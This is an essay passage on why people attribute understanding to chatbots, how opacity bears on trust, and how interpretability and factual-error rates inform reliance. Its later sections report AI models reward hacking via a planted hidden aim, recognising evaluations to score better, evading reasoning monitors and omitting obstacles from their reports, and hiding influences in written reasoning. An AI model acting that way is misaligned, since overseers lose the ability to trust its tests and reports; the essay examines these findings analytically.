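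Using chatbots appears to have the opposite effect from studying them, and it teaches people much more about what chatbots can do than about how they work. Colombatto and Fleming's 2024 survey found that the more often people used tools like ChatGPT, the more consciousness they attributed to them. Colombatto and colleagues cite an experiment in which seeing as few as three of ChatGPT's answers raised people's estimates of its mental capacities. In their own survey, though, higher ratings were associated with using companion apps such as Replika and not with using ordinary chatbots.

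### Explanations that satisfy, and explanations that predict

"It's only matrix multiplication" may also sound like a better explanation than it is. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people explanations of psychological findings, some with irrelevant facts about the brain added. These facts made bad explanations more satisfying to people without expertise in neuroscience. In 2016 Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor found that people also preferred explanations in other fields that included irrelevant details from a more fundamental science, such as chemistry in a biological explanation.

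The sister's remark has this form. It is true, it describes a lower level, and it doesn't explain why the model asked about the father rather than about the price of chisels. If the preference extends to explanations of software, which these studies didn't test, she and her brother may both feel that she has explained something. The preference might also help explain why the videos made people surer of their ratings without changing the average.

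Other research suggests which explanations would change people's views. In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that people see minds in other things partly because they want to predict what those things will do. Treating something as a person with wishes and beliefs is a familiar way to predict its behavior, so people should do this more often when a thing is hard to predict. In a later study by Waytz and colleagues, people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say the computers seemed to have minds of their own.

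Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, apply similar ideas to chatbots. They describe an experiment in which people walked through a virtual forest looking for other beings, although there were none. People reported more beings when the forest was misty, but their expectations made an even bigger difference. Those who believed there was a 95 per cent chance of meeting someone reported more beings than those who believed the chance was 5 per cent. Reinecke and colleagues suggest that Lemoine's expectations may have affected him in the same way. In one exchange he told LaMDA that he was assuming it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. Viewers of the companion video also learned from it what to expect.

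If this theory is right, an explanation should weaken the impression of a mind to the extent that it helps people predict the system. Anyone who has read ELIZA's script can predict its replies, so the impression should fade. The matrix description doesn't help anyone predict the next reply, so the man should still feel understood after his sister's remark. The machine video also fits, because it explained why a model's replies vary but left viewers no better at guessing them. But Chen and colleagues didn't measure how predictable people found the models, so this explanation of their result is still a guess.

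Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust, Reliability*, showed people part of the mechanism. Each of their 19 participants, almost all of them graduate students, saw a single answer from GPT-4 in one part of the session and sets of ten answers to the same question in the others, which made the effect of the random draws visible. Seeing ten answers made no statistically significant difference to how much participants trusted the model or how human they found it, but with so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. In interviews, one participant said that similar answers made the model look reliable. Another thought that the differing answers showed it was "really knowledgeable", but also said that answers which often disagreed would lower their trust in its output.

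Reinecke and colleagues propose combining an explanation with a demonstration of failure. A teacher would explain how language models work and why they sometimes invent things, then hand out a model's analysis of *Hamlet* that is mostly sound but discusses a scene that doesn't exist. The idea comes from experiments on misinformation, and nobody has yet shown that it works for chatbots. Unlike the machine video, this lesson would teach students what kind of mistake to look for.

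### What an impression is worth as evidence

Even if a third of a large international sample has felt that an AI understood them or seemed conscious, their reports may not be good evidence that it did or was. *AI models as consciousness attributors* separates whether a system is conscious from whether people say that it is. The cues that affect people's judgement need not be related to whatever would make the judgement true, and the same applies to understanding.

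Conversation is an especially powerful cue for treating something like a person. Reinecke and colleagues describe a study in which one-year-olds watched an adult talk to a box covered in brown fur, which beeped in reply as if taking turns. When the box later rotated, the infants looked in the direction it faced, as they do with people but not with ordinary objects. The tendency that misled them about the box serves them well with their parents. A language model triggers it whether or not the model understands anything.

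By Bayes' rule, the impression that a model understands is evidence that it does only if people are more likely to have that impression when the model understands than when it doesn't. The surveys report how often people have the impression, but not how much more often they have it when it is correct. A figure of 36.3 per cent is consistent with all of those models understanding their users or with none of them doing so. To compare the two cases, researchers would need another way to tell which models understand, which the surveys can't provide.

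People's behavior is no better as evidence, as the study of advice-taking shows. Participants believed the advice about populations came from ChatGPT, but Colombatto and colleagues had taken it from people who had answered the same questions earlier, so every piece of advice came from someone who understood the question. Participants who thought their adviser could barely reason were wrong about the actual adviser, but nothing in how they used the advice could have revealed the mistake. People can also rely on something without thinking it understands, as they do with thermometers.

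For the same reason, a video about matrices wouldn't prove the man wrong by persuading thousands of people that models understand nothing, or prove him right by failing to persuade them. A better experiment would test whether people respond to the right features of an explanation. Everyone would read the exchange about the chisel and rate how well the model had understood it. One group would then learn that the model multiplies matrices, which should not change their ratings. Another would learn that the model produces a question about lessons whenever "father" appears near the name of a tool, which should lower their ratings. A third would learn that the model's question changes when researchers alter its internal record of who owned the chisel, which should raise their ratings somewhat. If learning about the matrices lowered ratings as much as learning about the keywords did, the sister's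 remark would be persuasive for a bad reason.

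## Opaque weights and the grounds for trust

Suppose the man with the chisel also has an old tin of paint stripper and asks the model whether he can use it indoors. The answer now has to be right, because some old strippers give off fumes that can kill a person in a closed room. His sister tells him not to trust a machine when nobody knows how it works, and he replies that she has already told him it works by multiplying matrices.

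She could defend both remarks, because a system can be transparent in one way and opaque in another.

### Kinds of opacity

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell described three reasons why people can't see how an algorithm reaches its results. A company may keep the algorithm secret, as many AI companies do with their models' weights. A person may have access to it but lack the training to understand it. Or the algorithm may be so large, and so unlike human reasoning, that even an expert can't follow it.

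Keeping a model's weights secret creates access opacity, which a company can end by publishing them. A course in machine learning can remedy a lack of training. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel sets both problems aside and describes three things that skilled people with full access may still not know: which algorithm a program carries out, how its code carries out that algorithm, and what happened when a particular machine ran the program on particular data. Knowing one of these doesn't guarantee knowing the others.

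Creel says that someone with a neural network's weights and input could trace the response of every neuron and so predict the output, but still wouldn't know how the learned algorithm produces that result. This is functional opacity. The sister's two remarks are compatible because the model's arithmetic is fully transparent even though its reasoning is largely opaque.

Nanda and colleagues had every weight of their small addition network from the start, but they didn't know that it added angles on clocks until they analysed it. Their analysis removed the opacity without changing the weights. Conversely, ELIZA's original code was missing for decades, yet anyone who had read Weizenbaum's paper knew which algorithm it used.

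Could a large model be opaque to people forever? *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't then know all its "epistemically relevant elements", and as essentially opaque if, given her nature, she could never know them all. Humphreys thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque, because their computations are too fast and complex for anyone to reproduce. Creel replies that speed isn't the obstacle, because even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, but people can inspect it afterwards.

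Whether anyone can know a large model depends on which of its elements are relevant. If every multiplication is relevant, no one ever will. If only the algorithm is, the addition network gives some reason for hope, though a chat model may not have an algorithm short enough for anyone to grasp. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who says a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would give you only "a mountain of computer tape", in which you couldn't recognise turbulence or temperature. A printout of a language model's arithmetic would be similarly hard to interpret.

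### What publishing the weights changes

| What someone doesn't know | Does publishing the weights help? |
|---|---|
| What the weights are | Yes, completely |
| How to read them | No |
| Which algorithm they carry out | Only by letting researchers investigate |
| What happened in one conversation on a company's servers | Only in part |

Published weights allow outsiders to train probes, change activations and check a developer's claims. A 2025 exercise at Anthropic gives some evidence of how useful such access is. Researchers trained a model with the hidden aim of exploiting known faults in the programs that score its replies during training. One supposed fault was that these programs gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Three teams with access to the weights and the training data discovered the aim, while a fourth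 that could only chat with the model did not. The exercise involved only four teams, and the successful ones also had the training data, so it doesn't show how much the weights alone contributed.

Much of what happens in a conversation also depends on things outside the weights. A company may put its own instructions before the user's message, connect the model to a search engine or replace it overnight with a newer one. Hardware can also affect the results. Creel describes telescopes carried by balloons, in which cosmic rays flip stored bits and corrupt the data. Nobody could find that error by studying the program.

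Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford warn in *Seeing without knowing* that people sometimes assume that if they can see a system, they can understand and govern it. If the model's advice about the stripper put the man in hospital, published weights might help an expert investigate, but they wouldn't determine who was accountable.

### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will do a certain thing. Trust, in Baier's sense, also includes an expectation of goodwill. She illustrated the difference with Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who are supposed to have set their clocks by his daily walk. They relied on Kant, but they would have had no reason to feel betrayed if he had stayed in bed one day.

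Engineers and psychologists often use a less demanding definition from John Lee and Katrina See, which *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) adopts. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help you achieve your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose something. The man could trust a model in this sense without believing that it understood him, as he might trust a smoke alarm. He could also believe that it understood him perfectly and not trust it, because swindlers also need to understand their victims.

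Trust is calibrated when a person's reliance on a system rises and falls with how reliable it is on the task at hand. How reliable it has to be depends on what is at stake. If p is the chance that an answer is right, acting on it is worth the risk when

p × gain if right > (1 − p) × loss if wrong

which is the same as

p > loss ÷ (gain + loss)

If the man asks how to sharpen the chisel, the harm from a wrong answer might be half as large as the benefit of a right one, so he should act on any answer with a better than one in three chance of being right. If he asks about the paint stripper, a right answer saves him from carrying a chair into the garden, while the harm from a wrong one might be a thousand times as large as that benefit. The answer would need a chance of being right above 99.9%, so he would do better to read the tin.

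### Whether trust needs an explanation

The sister's advice rests on an argument that many people find convincing.

1. In a serious matter, nobody should rely on an answer without good reason to think that it is right.
2. Only an explanation of how a system reached its answer can provide that reason.
3. Nobody can explain how a language model reaches most of its answers.
4. So nobody should rely on those answers in a serious matter.

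Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider have a good reason to worry about opaque systems. Creel recounts that some of them considered using neural networks to choose which particle collisions to keep. The detector registers about 600 million a second, and they keep only about 100. If the network discarded something interesting, they wouldn't have the data to discover the mistake. Bjerring and Busch give a different reason in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, which considers medical systems that outperform doctors but whose workings doctors can't meaningfully understand. A doctor may then have a duty to follow the system's more accurate verdict but be unable to give the patient the reasons she needs to make her own decision.

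But the second premise is false. Durán and Formanek (2019), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that scientists can gain knowledge from a simulation without following its steps if the simulation is a reliable process. They name four sources of evidence for this reliability.

1. Tests that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match observations.
2. Checks that the results hold up when the assumptions change.
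3. The successes and failures of similar simulations in the past.
4. The judgement of experts in the field.

Doctors have long relied on this kind of evidence. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane didn't show how it relieves pain until more than seventy years later. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium since the middle of the twentieth century and still disagree about why it steadies moods. A convincing explanation can also do harm. Surgeons removed the breast, the muscles beneath it and the nearby lymph nodes from women with breast cancer because their theory of how the disease spread implied that cutting out more would save more lives. Researchers eventually compared this operation with less drastic ones in trials and found that women who had less removed lived as long.

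A language model can have the same kind of evidence, but less of it carries over to new versions and new uses. A climate simulation is reliable partly because its designers built established physics into it, whereas nobody builds chemistry into a language model. A tablet of aspirin contains the same compound that patients took in the trials, but developers replace their language models every few months, so much of a model's record may belong to its predecessor. People also take aspirin for a few well-studied purposes, while they ask language models about almost anything.

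Even a long record can conceal errors. Creel gives the example of two standard cosmology software packages. When scientists ran the same calculation in both and compared the outputs, they found coding errors that the field had been unaware of. This way of finding errors supports the defenders of track records, but the packages had been popular for years before anyone tried it.

### People are opaque too

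The sister trusts her dentist without having seen a scan of his brain, and a scan wouldn't help her decide whether to have the tooth out. She might say she trusts him because he can give reasons, but the reasons people give aren't always the real ones. In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right and said they chose it for its quality. Almost all denied that its position could have affected them.

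If opacity alone made trust unreasonable, people couldn't reasonably trust one another. But the comparison with language models has limits, because the sister knows a great deal about her dentist from the fact that they are both human. She knows that he will be worse at his job when he is tired, and that someone who can explain root canals in detail is unlikely to confuse a molar with an incisor. Language models can combine expert explanations with elementary mistakes, so she can infer less about a model's other answers from a few good ones.

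The dentist also knows he can lose his licence, whereas a model has nothing comparable to lose. This is a good reason to want somebody to be accountable for what a model does, but not to demand an explanation of its weights. The law can hold a drug company responsible for a medicine whose mechanism is unknown, and it could treat an AI company the same way.

Failures outside tested conditions are a harder problem. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described programs that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. In the hospital records, patients who also had asthma were less likely to die than the others, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment saved them. A program that learned this pattern would score well on any test drawn from the same records. But if a hospital used the program to decide who needed intensive care, the hospital would send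 home some of the patients in most danger.

Someone who could read the program's rules would see the rule about asthma and ask a doctor about it. Explanations have this advantage over track records, which show how often a method has worked. An explanation can show what that success depended on, and so when the method might stop working.

### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin concludes that people should use models simple enough to read for serious decisions. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) distinguishes such transparent-by-design models, like decision trees, from opaque ones that someone explains afterward.

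Rudin's 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* discusses COMPAS, a secret formula that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. A program that searches for short lists of rules found one about as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant's lawyer could read these rules and object to them, which she couldn't do with the details of a secret formula.

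Rudin has little faith in explanations added after a model is built. One popular method, LIME, varies the input slightly, measures how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. If the formula's output differs from the original model's in one case out of ten, the explanation is wrong about that case, and the user doesn't know which case it is. If the outputs always match, Rudin suggests using the formula instead of the original model.

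Her argument works best for decisions based on a table of meaningful facts, such as a defendant's age and record. Nobody has built a readable rule list that can hold a conversation, so someone who wants a chatbot can't choose a transparent one. But many of the questions people ask chatbots don't require a chatbot. A printed chart showing which solvents are safe indoors would serve the man better than any language model, because he could check every line of it, even though the chart would understand nothing.

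### The same arithmetic at different rates of error

If the man does ask a language model, how far he should rely on its answer depends partly on what it does when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in areas such as health, law and software, measures this. The firm divides a model's wrong answers by all the questions it failed to get right, including those it declined or answered only in part:

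guessing rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

The firm calls this the hallucination rate. "Guessing" is also slightly unfair, since some wrong answers may come from false information a model learned in training. The highest rate in the table comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). All the figures date from October and November 2026.

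| Model and effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |

Every model in the table multiplies matrices, so anyone who knew only that about them would have to rely on all of them equally, and would rely too much on some or too little on others. Knowing the weights wouldn't be enough either, because Gemini 4 Carbon's rate more than doubled between two settings that control how much computing it does before it answers.

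To see what the difference means for a user, suppose that two models each know the answers to 70 questions out of 100. On the other 30, one guesses at a rate of 4 per cent and the other at 59 per cent, and both decline the rest. The first gives about 1 wrong answer and the second about 18. When the models do give an answer, the chances that it is right are

70 ÷ (70 + 1.2) ≈ 98%

70 ÷ (70 + 17.7) ≈ 80%

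Either would do for advice about sharpening a chisel. Neither comes near the 99.9 per cent that the man needs for the paint stripper.

A model with a low guessing rate may still get few questions right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, 8 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 gets the most questions right, 79 per cent, but its overall score implies that it gives wrong answers to more than half of the rest. Someone might prefer the model with more correct answers if they can check them, and the model that guesses less if they can't.

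Rates also change quickly from one model to the next. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the firm's announcement of the test a year earlier, reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. A user who had learned how far to trust one model would have had to reassess that trust for the next.

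### When a model recognises the test

Another advantage of factual tests is that a model has no obvious way to score well on them except by knowing the answers or admitting when it doesn't. Tests of a model's conduct are less reliable, because a model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test.

This worry has some empirical basis. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing that it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Its results in most tests of conduct were about the same as before, but in two of them the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* adds that extra instructions in the company's coding tool greatly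 reduce these omissions. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the system card in detail in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Some invented numbers show how much evidence is lost when a model recognises tests. Suppose that a bad model would misbehave in 2 per cent of real conversations, and a good one never would. If the bad model can't recognise tests, its chance of passing 1,000 of them is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 600 million, so a clean record would be overwhelming evidence that a model is good. If it recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those, it misbehaves in only 0.2 per cent of all tests, and its chance of passing is

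0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135

The same clean record now shifts the odds by a factor of only about seven. If the bad model recognises every test, the record doesn't shift them at all, however many tests are run.

Developers also can't reliably find out what a model was doing by asking it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added two numbers was harmless, but models also leave out things that affected their answers. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers slipped hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

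Internal evidence could help here because it doesn't depend on what the model chooses to reveal. Suppose that a probe flags 90 per cent of bad models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of good ones. If it doesn't flag a particular model, the odds that the model is good improve by

0.95 ÷ 0.10 = 9.5

If this result is independent of the behavioural tests, the two together multiply the odds by about 70. That is much better than seven, though far from one in 600 million. It is hard to find out how often a probe misses a bad model, because researchers have few confirmed examples to test it on, and they made most of those bad on purpose.

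Internal evidence can also help people judge how reliable a model is in ordinary use. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* points out that language models mix sound mechanisms with shallow shortcuts, which affects how far people can trust them. If researchers could tell users which tasks a model handles with sound mechanisms, users could sensibly trust it on those tasks and not on others that look much the same.

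### Interpretability before a release

Developers have begun to use such evidence when they assess new models. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic found that the model often said during tests that someone seemed to be testing it. Researchers found and suppressed directions in its activations that distinguished artificial situations from realistic ones. Some kinds of misbehaviour then became more common, which suggests that recognising the tests had improved the model's results. Anthropic judged that the model still behaved better than earlier ones, and released it.

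In February 2026, researchers investigated why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes used a tool to work out an answer and then reported a different one. They traced the model's activations and found that it was relying on an answer it had already computed itself. The model's reply alone wouldn't have shown whether it had misread the tool's result or ignored it.

In both cases, interpretability added to an assessment that rested mostly on behaviour. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for a larger role in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He calls for something like a brain scan for models, and sets the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most of their problems by 2027. He argues that developers should keep it separate from training, as an independent check, because a model trained until its scan looked clean might learn to pass the scan while still having the problems.

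Neel Nanda, who led the study of the addition network and runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, published a more doubtful essay a few weeks later, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Current methods leave part of a model's activity unexplained, so a search that finds no deception may have missed it. It is much harder to show that something is absent from a network with billions of weights than to show that it is present. Nanda doesn't think behavioural tests are reliable enough either, for the reason GPT-6.2 illustrates. He recommends using both as layers of protection, hoping they will fail in different places.

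Amodei and Nanda disagree less than their titles suggest, since Amodei also says that the tools aren't ready and Nanda also wants people to develop them. The main question is whether interpretability can become dependable enough for a developer to release a powerful model largely on that basis. Nothing published by the end of 2026 comes close to that. A November 2026 review by Barez and colleagues lists false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability. For example, a developer who has found a dozen recognisable features may feel that she knows the model, much as the sister does.

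### What explanations do to reliance

Calibrated trust requires people to rely on a system more when it is right and less when it is wrong. A good explanation isn't enough to ensure this, and most experiments have found it difficult to achieve.

Sharma and colleagues asked 99 people to imagine that they were reporters choosing a headline with a model's help. The model justified its suggestions in various ways, and the researchers sometimes told it to give a false explanation. When people ranked several replies side by side, they trusted the ones with explanations more and the ones with false explanations less. When they rated each reply separately, neither difference was significant, and trust averaged close to 4 out of 5. People normally see one reply at a time, so the second result is closer to ordinary use. But headlines have no right answer, and the study didn't test whether people's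 trust was justified.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). People judged whether reviews were favourable and answered questions from a law school entrance test, with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The advice helped, but explaining it didn't help further. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

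Readable models don't solve the problem by themselves. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula. Those who could see the formula were better at predicting its output. But they were no better at deciding when to follow it, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at. This counts against Rudin's proposal, though a lawyer with a week to examine a rule list is in a better position than these volunteers, who had much less time.

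In a 2025 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues showed 308 people a language model's answers to factual questions. Explanations again made people rely more on the answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Chen and colleagues' video about next-word prediction had a similarly narrow effect. It made viewers more sensitive to contradictions but did not lower their overall trust in the model.

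Explanations that make an answer easier to check do help people decide when to rely on it. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people find the way out of mazes with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations didn't reduce the number of wrong answers people accepted in easy mazes, but they did in hard ones if the system drew its proposed route on the maze, because checking whether a line crosses a wall is much less work than solving the maze.

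A model could help the man in the same way by telling him that the danger comes from dichloromethane, a solvent in many old paint strippers, and that the label should list it. He could then look for it on the tin, whereas his sister's explanation gives him nothing to check.
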